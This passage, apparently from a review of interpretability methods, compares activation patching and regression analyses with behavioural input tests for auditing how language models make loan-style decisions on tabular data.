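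Comparing quantities with units, such as 300 metres and 2 kilometres, is closer to the example of pay amounts and pay periods. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), the researchers first fitted a simple regression to a language model's answers, which suggested that the answers depended on the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units. They then looked for these two differences inside Qwen3-4B-Base and changed them. This moved the answers in the predicted direction more reliably than changing the alternatives they tested. Work on tabular decisions could follow this approach well, because the regression that describes the behaviour also supplies a specific hypothesis to test inside the network. Fitting a regression that predicts a high proportion of decisions correctly, as Freedman and Toni did, would be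 the first half of such a study.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies activation patching to whole tables, but in TabPFN, a network built specifically for tables and not a language model. On one dataset, shuffling the labels cut R² from 0.867 to −0.048, and patching restored it to exactly 0.867. The patch made the internal representations of the test rows identical to the original ones, which guaranteed the original predictions, so the recovery is little evidence of which columns mattered. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) applies activation patching to loan decisions by a fine-tuned language model, so the method is feasible for decisions like the lender's.

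Comparing two numbers is much simpler than weighing 20 columns, and in most of these experiments researchers don't ask the model which features it used. Adding step 6, where the researcher patches the same activations while the model ranks the features, would connect these experiments to self-reports.

### When behaviour is enough

For many purposes, the lender doesn't need to know how the model computes its decisions. A well-designed input test can directly establish whether changing an applicant's region changes the decision, if that is what a regulator wants to know. Two models that give the same decision on every possible application treat applicants identically, whether they add up points or use a stored table, so an auditor can reasonably ignore the difference. Input tests also work on a closed model that the lender can use only through an API and whose activations it can't read or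 change.

This is a strong argument, and the faults of internal methods make it stronger. A flip rate measured on realistic applications is better evidence of whether the model's decisions depend on region than an uncertain account of what a few layers compute. Calling the result "behavioural dependence" instead of "the model's reasoning" would also avoid most of Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, with no drawback.

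Measuring sensitivity to inputs works less well for applications that nobody has tested. Confusing two procedures does harm only if they disagree on some possible input, and they may do so even if they agree on every tested one. Suppose every application in a lender's audit gives monthly or annual pay. One model converts the amount to annual pay, while another has learned only that "monthly" goes with smaller numbers. They could make the same decisions throughout the audit and then differ on the first applicant who is paid weekly. Internal evidence about how the model handles pay periods could lead the lender to test weekly pay before that applicant applies.
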